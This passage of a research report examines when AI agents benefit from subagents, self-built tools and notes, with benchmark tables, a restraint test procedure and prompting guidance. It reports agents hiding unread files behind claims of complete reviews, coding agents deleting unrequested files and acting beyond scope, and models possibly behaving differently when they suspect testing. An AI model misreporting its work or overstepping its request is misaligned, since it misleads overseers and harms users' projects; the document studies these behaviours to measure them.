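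Tang and colleagues, however, prove that the relative advantage of using several agents grows without limit as a task requires more sequential steps. Another group gave each step of a million-step task to a separate agent and completed the task without an error, which no single agent comes close to doing.

The two arguments are compatible if a single agent makes more mistakes as its context fills up, while each handover has a roughly constant risk. In an invented example, an agent has a 0.1% chance of an error at its first step, 0.2% at its second and so on. Starting a new agent every five steps instead carries a 5% chance of losing something important at each handover.

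| Steps | Expected errors, single agent | Expected errors, new agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.080 |
| 20 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 40 | 0.820 | 0.470 |

The single agent does better on tasks of fewer than 20 steps and worse on longer ones. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* applies this approach to reconciling a ledger. It measures how a single agent's success changes with the length of the task and how much a handover loses. From those two measurements alone, it predicts when agents that take five steps each should start to do better than the single agent. A developer could measure the same two things for their own tasks. The break-even length will keep changing, because better models tend to make fewer mistakes in long contexts but may also write better handovers.

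### Subagents that plan and check

Subagents that plan or check the work don't divide it up, so the benefits of parallel work don't apply to them. Lu and colleagues tested this arrangement in CUAWright, their terminal-based harness for operating computers. The main agent could call a planner, which wrote a plan and criteria for success, and a verifier, which checked the finished work against those criteria. Lu and colleagues ran the same 105 desktop tasks with and without these subagents:

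| Set-up | Partial score | Fully completed | Cost per task | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 67.9% | 27.6% | $4.4 | 101 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 67.3% | 24.7% | $5.3 | 151 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 63.2% | 25.7% | $10.1 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 with subagents | 60.4% | 23.8% | $9.6 | 137 |

With subagents, GPT-5.6 Sol completed about three fewer tasks and GPT-5.5 completed two fewer. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Neither model showed any sign of a benefit that would justify the extra turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol also cost about 20% more per task.

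After reading the records, Lu and colleagues concluded that the planner often wrote inaccurate criteria, so the verifier checked the work against the wrong standard. They also found that both models already check their own answers without a separate verifier. All the agents shared the 300-step limit, so on the longest tasks the planner and verifier may have used steps that the main agent needed.

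The result doesn't conflict with Opus 4.6's gain on BrowseComp, where the work can be split into separate searches. It is more relevant to Anthropic's advice about checking work, which differs by model. For Fable 5, Anthropic says separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to work better than asking the model to criticise its own work. For Opus 5, it tells developers to remove instructions that ask for verification by a subagent, because the model checks its work anyway and removing them saves tokens with no loss of quality.

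The quality of the standard each verifier checks against may explain part of the difference. Anthropic recommends that Fable 5's verifiers check long-running work against a specification written before the work begins. CUAWright's verifier used criteria that another model had guessed from a short request. A fresh check seems most likely to be worthwhile when the task is long, the requirements are written down and the main model doesn't already check thoroughly.

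### Effects on cost and time

A subagent can improve the result but cost too much, or save money without improving the result. Turns, tokens, cost and waiting time also don't always rise or fall together. GPT-5.5 took nearly twice as many turns with CUAWright's subagents but cost 5% less per task.

On in-depth research with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three existing methods that Yuan and colleagues tested processed 16% to 39% more input tokens than a single agent. SAIGE processed 2% fewer than the single agent but produced 20 million output tokens, compared with the single agent's 7 million. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, SAIGE would achieve its higher score at almost exactly the same cost as the single agent, leaving aside discounts for resent text.

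That holds only for a small team. On everyday tasks, SAIGE did best with a maximum of four agents, including the main one:

| Maximum agents | Score | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 million |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172 million |
| 4 | 71.8 | 185 million |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 million |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 million |

Going from four agents to six nearly doubled the input and lowered the score by 7.8 points. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score, from 71.8 to 66.4 with one extra level and to 63.2 with two. These tasks had an average of 2.8 bridges, enough to split a task into about four parts, so a fifth agent would usually have had no natural part to work on.

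Coordination can take more effort than the task itself. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for agents that didn't communicate, 285% for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid ones. Communication catches some mistakes. By one measure, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, errors grew 17.2-fold without communication and 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. But the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

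Subagents save time only if the main agent has something else to do. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that letting the main agent continue while subagents run shortens coding tasks on average, with similar quality, token use and cost. The harness has to return control to the main agent as soon as a subagent starts and deliver the subagent's result later. Even then, Fable 5.1 often waits, and the time saved comes from the runs where it keeps working.

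Subagents can also save money by moving work to a cheaper model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's results for a setup where the mid-range Sonnet 5 does the work and consults Fable 5 about once per task. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, it reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance at 63% of the cost, or about 32% less per solved problem. The saving is worthwhile if failures are easy to detect and redo, but less so if each one takes an engineer an hour to find.

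The clearest evidence from everyday use comes from GitHub, which changed Copilot CLI's instructions to make delegation more selective. Under the new policy, the main agent handles focused work itself and delegates when a task needs broad exploration or separate context, or can run in parallel. GitHub compared the old and new versions on live users:

- Tool failures per session fell by 23%.
- Waiting time fell by 5% near the slowest end of sessions and by 3% for moderately slow ones.
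- The average time that subagents' models spent running fell by 12% per user.
- GitHub's quality measures showed no decline.

Using fewer subagents may explain only part of this improvement, because the new instructions also told the main agent to write more specific briefs and keep working while subagents ran. GitHub didn't publish the change in token costs or describe its quality measures. Still, the harness that delegated less gave users the same quality with fewer failures, so at least some of the earlier subagents were unnecessary.

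### Should a subagent need a request?

The case for letting the model decide is that it knows more about the task than the user does at the start. A user who asks for a bug fix can't tell whether it will take one search or a survey of the whole codebase. Willison relayed advice to let Fable judge when to write tests rather than follow fixed rules, and he applied the same idea when he asked it to delegate coding to cheaper models. Also, if users had to request each subagent, only those who know that subagents exist and when they help would benefit.

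The case for starting subagents only when the user asks is that the user pays for them and may not see them start. Models' judgement also varies too much to trust by default. On the same accounting tasks, one model started an average of 4.9 subagents and another fewer than 0.5, with no matching difference in benefit. Advice written for one model can be wrong for its successor, so a user who relies on a model's judgement may get very different behaviour within months.

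*Singularity-Bench* shows what each policy can miss. After neither agent chose to start a subagent, the researchers ran the task again and required at least five subagent tasks. The score was the income that each agent's server would earn per hour of use of a graphics processor:

| Model | Alone | With required subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $7.31 | $10.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $9.70 | $2.09 |

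Opus 5.5 earned 41% more with subagents, so its earlier decision to work alone seems to have been a mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol earned 78% less with them, so it was right to work alone. Judging by the run's notes and logs, the drop came from how GPT-6.1 Sol organised the delegation it was required to do, which differed from how Opus 5.5 divided the work. GPT-6.1 Sol kept much of the slow example server it had started with, handled half as many requests at once as in its earlier design, and left out a standard technique for generating text faster.

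This was one task, with one run for each figure, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. But the result weakens the idea that an explicit request makes delegation safe, because GPT-6.1 Sol did much worse when explicitly told to use five subagents. A request shows that the user accepts the cost, but the task may still not divide well. Users who want subagents may do better to say what the subagents should achieve and let the model decide how many to use.

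GitHub's experiment supports automatic delegation with a better policy, although it compared two automatic policies and didn't test a rule that users must ask for subagents. Automatic delegation is a reasonable default for subagents that only read, because a mistake usually just wastes some tokens and time. The case for asking first is stronger when several subagents will edit the same files or when a large team could multiply the bill. Mistakes then do more harm, and the user may be the only one who knows whether the result is worth it.

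Developers can test whether to use subagents on their own tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running the current single-agent version and the proposed team on the same tasks, and adopting the team only if it meets both a quality requirement and a cost limit. Developers also need to check that the subagents ran. When *Singularity-Bench* allowed subagents but did not require them, a single agent did all the work in both set-ups, even though both had multi-agent tools. Comparing those scores with the earlier single-agent runs would not have shown whether subagents help.

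## Measuring restraint

GitHub's comparison suggested that some of Copilot CLI's subagents were unnecessary. Just counting the subagents could not have shown this. Restraint means making few unnecessary additions while still making the ones that help, so a test of restraint has to establish which additions would have helped.

### Why a low count is not restraint

An agent may make few additions because it can't make them. When Sun, Liu and colleagues (*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, 2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether it needed a tool before acting, the model made almost no tool calls and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It kept writing that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call.

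The harness can also keep an agent from adding subagents. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, let coding agents decide whether to use subagents for file reviews. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of 100 runs, while Opus 5 appeared not to use them unless asked. The paper cites a user's report that Claude Code instructs Opus 5 not to start subagents without a request, so Opus 5's low count is weak evidence about its judgement.

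A capable agent may also miss additions that would help it. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents streams of 60 maths problems and let them write up to three reusable scripts. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the fewest scripts of the four models, and none in 13 of its 24 sessions. Most of the problems were too hard to solve without a script, so it lost points it could have earned.

Two models can have similarly low counts for different reasons. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models long-division problems and 4 to 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. Qwen3.5 27B found the working tool in 2% of cases and Qwen3 32B in 6%. Qwen3.5 27B solved 157 of its 180 problems by hand, so it had little reason to look for a tool. Qwen3 32B rarely looked for one even though it solved none of its problems by hand.

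### A test procedure

A developer can find out whether an agent adds only what pays by comparing its choices with measured results:

1. Choose tasks that vary in how much an addition is likely to help. For a saved tool or note, use sequences of tasks in which the same job comes back a known number of times.
2. Run each task or sequence several times with the addition forbidden and several times with it required. Keep the model, the harness and the limits the same.
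3. Put a price on the results and subtract all the costs, including failed attempts, review, upkeep and supervision. The addition pays if the average is higher with it than without it.
4. Run the tasks again and let the agent choose.
5. Change the number of repeats and the stated costs of review, upkeep and supervision, one at a time, and see whether the agent's choice moves with each.

The ban has to be narrow, unlike the one in the CUAWright experiment, which also stopped the agent from editing documents directly. The requirement should be loose, because a demanding one can harm the work, as the five compulsory subagents in *Singularity-Bench* seem to have done for GPT-6.1 Sol. Requiring at least one subagent, and letting the agent decide what to use it for, comes closer to what the agent would do by choice. The result applies only to the model and harness tested.

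Smyth and colleagues have already carried out much of this procedure for subagents. In 1,200 further runs, six models reviewed files under instructions that either required or prohibited delegation, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and instruction. The prompts and workspaces were otherwise identical. Requiring delegation increased the share of runs that opened every file in both the Claude and GPT families.

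When a review was incomplete despite the use of subagents, the final report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Anyone relying on such a review therefore has to check what the agents read. To judge whether the subagents were worth using, a developer would have to weigh the extra coverage against that checking time and the extra tokens.

#### Changing the repeats and the costs

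The script priced earlier, which has a break-even count of 20, shows how an agent should respond in the final step. Each use saves $0.12 after running costs and failures. The table starts from 30 expected uses and makes one change at a time:

| Change | Uses | Fixed costs | Net gain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $2.40 | $1.20 | Build |
| Fewer repeats | 10 | $2.40 | −$1.20 | Don't build |
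| Review costs $2.40 more | 30 | $4.80 | −$1.20 | Don't build |
| Upkeep costs $2.40 more | 30 | $4.80 | −$1.20 | Don't build |
| Supervision costs $2.40 more | 30 | $4.80 | −$1.20 | Don't build |

Each of the four changes lowers the script's net value by $2.40, so an agent that weighs all the costs should stop building it in every case. If the agent stops when review costs more but still builds when upkeep costs more, it is ignoring upkeep. Making all four changes at once would hide which cost it ignores.

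The test should also include changes that make building worthwhile. An agent that builds less whenever a prompt mentions money would get all four changed cases right, but it would fail a case where a lower upkeep cost made the script worth building.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Needless-addition rate | Of the tasks where an addition doesn't pay, the share in which the agent makes one |
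| Missed-addition rate | Of the tasks where an addition pays, the share in which the agent doesn't make one |
| Regret | The total value of the best choice in every task, minus the total value of the agent's choices |
| Reuse rate | The share of additions that the agent uses more than once, with the counting rule stated |
| Leftovers | Whatever the agent leaves behind after a task that nobody asked for and that isn't worth keeping |
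| Sensitivity to stated costs | The change in how often the agent makes an addition when one stated cost changes |

Regret is the most complete of these measures, but it needs a clear standard for the best choice. That standard can assume perfect foresight, but basing it on what the agent knew at the time separates bad judgement from bad luck.

Reuse rates are hard to compare because the counting rules differ. The 24.7% reported for CUAWright covers repeated use within one task, while *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents doing office work, counts use in later tasks. A high reuse rate also doesn't prove that the tools helped. On one set of tasks in the office-work study, Claude Opus 4.8 made 21 tools, ran 19 and used 12 (57%) again in later tasks, but the tools brought no detectable gain in the average score. Calls to them succeeded about as often as freshly written commands (94.0%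 against 95.3%).

To find what an agent has left behind, a tester can record the files, memory entries, running processes, scheduled jobs and permissions before and after each task. The leftovers are the additions that the user did not ask for and that are not useful enough to keep, which somebody may later have to identify and remove.

### A worked example

Suppose a test has 200 tasks, and an addition is worthwhile in 100 of them. A needless addition costs $2 and a missed one costs $1.

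| Agent | Additions | Needless | Missed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 150 | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) | $120 + $10 = $130 |
| Selective | 80 | 10 (10%) | 30 (30%) | $20 + $30 = $50 |
| Never adds | 0 | 0 (0%) | 100 (100%) | $0 + $100 = $100 |

The selective agent loses least, although it makes 80 additions. The eager agent loses most, even though it makes the right choice in 130 tasks and the agent that never adds does so in only 100. Most of the eager agent's mistakes are the kind with the larger loss, which the percentage of correct choices doesn't reflect.

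The number of additions isn't enough to judge an agent's restraint either. An agent that made 80 additions at random would, on average, make 40 needless ones, miss 60 worthwhile ones and lose $140. The selective agent, which also makes 80 additions, loses $50.

The ranking depends on the prices. If a missed addition cost more than $5, the eager agent would do better than the selective one. Publishing both error rates lets readers apply their own prices. For an exact result, they also need the gain or loss on each task, because one missed addition may matter far more than another.

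### Tests of tool building

*Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) tests whether agents discover that they can build a useful tool, and whether they then use it well. The agent has to open eight locked doors within 36 actions. Examining a door produces a key to a random door, and the keys can repeat, so opening all eight this way takes about 30 actions on average.

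Examining a door also produces one of three types of part. One of the three possible pairs combines into a machine that makes the right key for any door. With the machine, the job can take as few as 17 actions. The parts and the machine have meaningless names that change every time, so a model can't easily rely on what it learned in training.

Five models each made eight attempts:

| Model | Built the machine | Opened every door | Actions that made no progress |
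|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 6 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 3 | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro built the machine most often but tied for the fewest successes. Every agent that built the machine used it. The agents lost by wasting actions, both while looking for the right pair and afterwards, for example by making keys they already had.

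With only eight attempts per model, one attempt changes a rate by 12.5 percentage points. The benchmark can also detect only missed additions, not needless ones. It uses eight doors, and building lowers the expected number of actions whenever there are at least three, so building is always the better plan.

*Lomekwi* extends the game to nine versions, with 180 attempts per model, and breaks down the chance of success as C × R × E + G. C is the chance that the agent gathers the right parts, R the chance that it then builds the machine, E the chance that it succeeds after building, and G the chance that it succeeds without building. C and E generally rose with model size, while R fell, and Opus built the machine less often than Haiku. A developer who saw only the success rate couldn't tell whether an agent needed help finding parts, deciding to build or using the machine.

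#### When to spend a limited allowance

*AllocBench* comes closer to the rent-or-buy problem. Its streams contain eight types of problem, three of which make up 85% of the total on average, and an agent that can write only three scripts should save them for those types. A sensible approach is to wait until a type comes up a second time. Wang and Xu gave models the same streams in several forms, including a game of keeping coloured balls. The table shows how often the models committed to a type the first time they saw it, as a share of all their commitments:

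| Model | Coloured balls | Code required but never run | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 39% | 100% |

All four models could wait for evidence in the game, but they seldom did so when they had to write working scripts. Testing an agent only with questions about hypothetical tools may therefore overstate its restraint. Both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off, so they might do better in normal use.

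Building at first sight can do about as well as waiting for a repeat. In simulations where all mixes of problem types were equally likely, building at first sight scored 36.7 points and waiting scored 37.0. The gap was wider on the benchmark's own streams, 43.0 to 34.6, because Wang and Xu always put a rare type among the first three problems. Some of the agents' regret comes from this placement, which they could not have foreseen.

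They also tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 responds to a stated penalty for tools. Each solved problem earned one point, and each tool deducted between 0 and 24 points. At 24 points, almost no tools would be worth making, even with perfect hindsight. When Haiku had to write code and could make three tools, it took 97% of its chances to commit at first sight with no penalty, and 99% at the highest penalty. In the ball game, the figure fell from 23% to 6%.

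Despite that fall, which suggests sensitivity to price, Haiku's regret in the game at the highest price was 33.5 points, not much better than the 38.6 points when it wrote code. Haiku waited longer to buy but still bought. A measure of sensitivity should therefore include the number and cost of an agent's additions as well as their timing.

### Tests of tool overuse

Many more tests measure whether agents call supplied tools unnecessarily. They don't cover building a tool, but their methods also apply to it. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same questions with and without tools. It defines the overuse rate as α × β, where α is the share of questions a model can answer without tools and β is the share of those on which it uses a tool anyway. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on school maths problems was above 50%.

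This formula can make a weak model look more restrained than it is. A model that can answer 80% of questions alone, but uses a tool on half of those, has an overuse rate of 40%. A model that can answer only 20% alone, but uses a tool on all of those, has a rate of 20%. The needless-addition rate avoids this problem because it corresponds to β, which is 50% for the stronger model and 100% for the weaker one.

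Tests also need to include tasks that require a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues use tasks at three levels of difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on the 750 easiest tasks. They also found that telling models to use tools sparingly often cut needed calls on hard tasks. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) also separates tasks that need a tool from tasks that don't, and adds tasks that mix the two.

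*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) includes control tasks that offer tools but need none. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on these tasks was 89 percentage points lower than Qwen2.5-72B's because it called tools whether or not it needed them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average of 0.93 tool calls on maths problems that it classes as simple.

Two other studies deal more directly with cost. *CostBench* (2025) assigns random prices to tools, so an agent has to work out the cheapest plan from the prices it sees rather than rely on habit. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compares three web-browsing systems with their tools switched on and off. Tools generally raised token use, and only one of the three systems finished in fewer steps with them.

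### Tests of unrequested changes

An agent can also add something that nobody wanted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether coding agents act outside the scope of harmless requests. In one case, three of four agents deleted an old settings file. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades each departure from the request by its size, its stakes and how easy it was to reverse. It also considers whether the agent asked first, explained how to undo the change, mentioned it afterwards or said nothing.

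The same grades would be useful for what an agent leaves behind. A user can remove a script in seconds if the agent lists it in its summary with the command to delete it. An undisclosed scheduled job may run for months before anybody notices it.

*DelegationBench* (2026) is about when an agent should ask permission and, despite its name, doesn't involve subagents. It has 48 matched pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair differ in only one feature, such as the stakes or whether the action can be reversed. This design would also work for tests of stated costs.

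These tests check whether an action was authorised, not whether it was useful. An agent may add an approved tool that uses more time or compute than it ever saves, or write an unrequested note that saves hours. It needs to pass tests of both authorisation and usefulness.

### Tests of delegation choice

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, measure needless and missed delegation separately. They labelled 89 office and research tasks as needing subagents and 77 as not needing them. These are the results for five of the eight models:

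| Model | Needless delegation | Missed delegation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% |

MiniMax M3 delegated least, but it missed about four in five of the tasks labelled as needing subagents. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on nearly every task. It cost $4.20 more per task and solved fewer tasks than when it worked alone.

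The labels are a weak guide to whether delegation is worthwhile. Ding and colleagues based them on whether parts of a task could run at the same time, or would otherwise fill the main agent's context. When they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal delegation plans, it solved about as many tasks as it did alone and took about 13% fewer steps, but its successful runs cost roughly three times as much. For a user who cares more about money than speed, the agent was probably right to skip many of the delegations counted as "missed". Kimi K3 missed half of the delegations the labels called for, yet the option to delegate raised its success rate by 10.2 points and saved $0.40 a task. Running each task both with delegation forbidden and with it required would measure the effect of delegating directly, without relying on labels.

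*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let an agent hand parts of its work to any of 11 models and varied what the agent knew about them. The share of handovers that went to the most suitable model ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%, but average quality hardly changed, so the final score alone would not have shown the difference.

Perfect delegation would raise scores by an estimated 15 to 31 points. This is an optimistic limit because it assumes another model could take over the whole task and succeed as often as it had on similar work. The published experiment also has no condition without delegation, so it can't show whether a particular handover helped.

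### Costs that the tests omit

Human time is the most common omission. Tests that end after one session also leave out upkeep.

| Test | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Klein-Seetharaman | Actions | Tokens, review, upkeep, supervision |
| Wang and Xu | Tools allowed, and a build price in one version | Tokens, review, upkeep, supervision |
| Qian and colleagues; Sun, Liu and colleagues; Soni | Tool calls and wrong answers | Building, review, upkeep, supervision |
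| *CostBench* | Prices of supplied tools | Review, upkeep, supervision |
| *Continuation audits*; *DelegationBench* | Permission and possible harm | Tokens and upkeep |
| Ding and colleagues | Model fees, steps and success | Human review and supervision |
| Gao and colleagues | Model fees, waiting time and quality | Human review and supervision |
| Smyth and colleagues | Unread files and misleading reports | Tokens and the time to check reports |

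A developer can account for some of these drawbacks without designing a new benchmark. For example, they could time a reviewer on 20 of the tools that agents wrote and subtract the average review time from each tool's gain.

### Threats to validity

#### Noisy runs

The same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a single pair of runs can't show whether an addition helped. Ding and colleagues compared 1,328 pairs of runs, one with subagents available and one without. In 559 pairs, the agent that had subagents available solved the task without using them. It did better than in the matching run 305 times and worse 254 times. These differences must come from chance and the different prompts, since no subagent took part.

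Suppose the value of a run typically varies by $3 and an addition raises that value by $1. Distinguishing that gain from chance takes about 72 runs with the addition and 72 without it. Running 18 similar tasks four times in each condition would be enough, if the addition has a similar effect on all 18.

Noise also inflates regret. Suppose additions make no difference in any of 200 tasks, but the measured differences typically vary by $1. If the tester treats whichever condition scored higher as the best choice, an agent that never adds anything will appear to lose about $80 in total. The tester can avoid this by using half of the runs to identify the best choice and the other half to measure its value. Tasks where the better choice is still unclear should have their own category.

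#### Prompts that reveal the desired answer

A prompt can turn a test of judgement into a test of following instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* warns that stating what an agent may do lets it match its actions to the text without inferring the limits. In *DelegationBench*, models scored 97.3% to 100% once the prompt stated the rules. A hint can also encourage tool use. When Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues told Qwen3.5 27B that exactly one of its tools could solve the problem, it found that tool 60% of the time, up from 2%.

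The free-choice prompt should therefore not praise restraint, recommend tools or give examples of good delegation. Information about the resources an addition requires can appear where an employee would find it, such as in a project guide that gives the time needed for a code review. The wording should stay the same in every condition, with only the numbers changing. If the agent makes more additions when they require fewer resources and fewer additions when they require more, the mere mention of resources can't explain its choices.

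#### Additions relabelled as inline work

An agent can avoid saving a tool by writing the same code again whenever it needs it. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes agents that write an average of four programs per query and copy code from earlier programs into later ones. Copied code isn't an addition under the test used for tools so far, because the agent has to write it again. But it still uses tokens and may need checking.

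Testers should search the logs for repeated blocks of code and report them alongside saved tools. They should also include all work in the total cost, however the agent labels it. An agent then can't reduce its regret just by pasting a script 20 times instead of saving it once, even though it will have made fewer additions.

The count has to come from the logs because agents' own reports are unreliable. In the runs where Smyth and colleagues let agents choose, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of reviews. In 80.4% of those reviews, they either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the unopened files. The harness must also collect each subagent's separate log.

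#### Models that suspect a test

A model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently from usual. It might make fewer additions if it thinks the test measures restraint, or more if it thinks the test measures skill, so it is hard to predict whether the results will overstate or understate its usual restraint.

Smyth and colleagues reduced the risk that agents would behave differently in tests than in everyday use by running proprietary models in their makers' own harnesses, with neutral prompts and ordinary-looking work. They avoided multiple-choice questions and didn't interview the agents afterwards. A developer can go further by using copies of real past tasks and comparing the results with logs of everyday use. If an agent saves a script in 10% of test tasks but 40% of similar real ones, the developer shouldn't trust the test result.

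#### Costs that appear months later

A test that ends when the task does can't show whether a saved tool will break months later or an outdated note will mislead the agent in a later session. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent that keeps its changes with a frozen copy that doesn't, using tasks that weren't involved in creating the changes. The results should include any tasks on which the changed agent does worse.

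Developers can replay a project's history to measure the effect of an agent's additions over several months without waiting that long. They start with a copy of the project from six months ago and let the agent make its additions. They then apply the project's real changes in order and give the agent later tasks, once with its additions and once without them. The difference in results includes any harm from broken tools and outdated notes. A private project is best, because a public project's later history may be in the model's training data.

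A replay doesn't capture the time people spend maintaining additions, or the effects of changes missing from the project's records, such as a new model. To measure the maintenance, the developer could follow a random sample of real additions for several months and record each repair and the minutes it took. The developer can then include that time in the test and see whether the agent's choices would still have been worthwhile.

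## Limiting additions with instructions, caps and approvals

If tests show that an agent makes too many needless additions, a developer can limit them in five ways. From loosest to firmest, these are general advice, a stated condition, a numerical cap, a validation step before the harness accepts an addition, and human approval. The model has to interpret advice and conditions, so it can misapply or ignore them. The harness enforces the other three regardless of what the model decides, but a firm limit can also block additions that would have helped.

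### General advice

Anthropic offers developers a sample instruction against over-engineering for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to create extra files and unrequested abstractions. Under the part that applies to tools, the model should not create helpers for one-time operations or design for hypothetical future needs. This advice uses few tokens and prevents the most obvious waste, which is building a reusable tool for a job that comes up once.

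An instruction to make additions only for recurring jobs fails when the agent misjudges how often a job will come up, which it often can't know. The instruction also doesn't account for additions that take little effort, such as a saved script, which can be worthwhile even if used only once.

Pieces of advice can also conflict. In the same guide, Anthropic recommends setup scripts that start servers and run tests when a job will span several context windows, because they save repeated work. An agent that receives both pieces of advice has to work out which one applies. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a similar problem in Claude Code, where a single request could include instructions both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. The model could generally work out what the user wanted but had to think more carefully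 first.

Another of Anthropic's samples has the agent delete its temporary scripts and helper files when the task ends. This leaves less for people to maintain, but it doesn't prevent any additions. The agent may also delete a script that could have been useful in later tasks.

### Stated conditions

A condition is more precise than advice because it names the cases in which the agent may make an addition. Anthropic's sample instruction for Opus 5, a model that delegates readily, sets four conditions for using subagents:

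| Condition | What it prevents | Useful delegation it can block |
|---|---|---|
| The task is large, independent and can run in parallel | Start-up and handover costs that a small or closely connected job can't repay | A long job that needs its own context but can't be split |
| The agent couldn't finish it in a handful of tool calls | Subagents for simple searches | A job that turns out longer than the agent predicted |
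| The subagent isn't there to check the agent's own work | Repeating checks that Opus 5 already makes | A fresh review against written requirements |
| One subagent is used instead of several if one is enough | Several subagents learning the same background | Parallel work when somebody is waiting |

The instruction ends with more general advice, to keep the number of subagents low, without giving a specific limit. The whole text is only 63 words long, so its main drawback is the useful delegation it prevents.

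Small differences in wording can change which tasks qualify. Anthropic's general sample allows a subagent if a task can run in parallel, needs isolated context or is independent of other work. The Opus 5 sample requires the task to be both independent and suitable for parallel work. If an agent has to find one error in a very long test log, nothing can run in parallel, but a subagent would keep the log out of the main agent's context window. The general sample permits a subagent here, while the Opus 5 sample, read literally, does not. A developer whose tasks produce a lot of text like this could add isolated context as a separate reason to delegate.

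Neither sample mentions price or urgency, so they give an agent no reason to choose differently during an outage than in an overnight run. A developer could add the typical cost of a subagent and whether someone is waiting, then test whether the agent's choices change.

Claude Code applies a stricter condition to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on Claude Code, the harness adds an instruction for Opus 5 not to use the subagent tool unless asked. This confirms the user report that Smyth and colleagues cited. Developers who replace the standard system prompt have to add a delegation instruction themselves. Claude Code's instruction prevents useful unrequested subagents as well as needless ones, so users have to know when a subagent would help.

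#### The scope instruction for Fable 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes does more than an open-ended request calls for, such as fixing nearby code or committing too many test files to the project. Anthropic offers an instruction that sets conditions for each kind of extra:

- The model may fix an existing bug only if the requested feature can't work without the fix. Otherwise it reports the bug in its summary.
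- If the request is ambiguous, the model builds the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support, and states its assumption. It doesn't build the other readings as well.
- It commits tests only if the task asks for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change, with roughly one test for each stated behaviour.
- It may write scratch scripts to check its work, but it shouldn't turn them into permanent test files.

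Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and committed test code fall substantially with this instruction, with no measurable change in task success, but it gives no figures for either result. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't tell how large a loss of quality the comparison could have missed. Task success also wouldn't show whether an omitted test would have caught a fault months later.

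Most of these extras change the user's project, not the agent. But the distinction between scratch scripts and permanent tests would also suit tools that an agent makes for itself. The agent can use any temporary script that helps, and the condition applies only to things that other people would have to maintain. The drawback is a longer summary, because the user has to read about each bug the agent left alone.

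#### Why an instruction can misfire on the next model

The result of an instruction depends on how the model would behave without it. Suppose subagents are worth using in 30% of a developer's tasks, and a model uses them in 50%. An instruction that lowers its use by 20 percentage points brings the rate to 30%. If the next model uses them in 35% of tasks and the instruction has the same effect, the rate falls to 15%. The agent then fails to use subagents in at least half of the tasks where they are worth using.

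The same thing happens with instructions that encourage an action. Anthropic says that asking Claude to check its answer before finishing reliably catches errors, except with Opus 5, which already checks without being asked. Developers wrote forceful prompts, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", for models that used tools too rarely. With Opus 4.5 and 4.6, those prompts can cause needless tool use, so Anthropic recommends a plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

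A model may also follow an instruction more literally than its writer intended. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 may report fewer of the bugs it finds if a developer asks it to be conservative in a code review. Asking a model to be conservative about making tools could similarly keep it from making useful ones.

Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt included instructions not to create planning or analysis documents unless the user asked, and to work from the conversation instead of intermediate files. Anthropic found that such rules had prevented bad results with older models but were wrong for some requests, and that newer models could make these decisions themselves. The published result covers only coding performance, so it doesn't show whether the models now create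 more files or subagents.

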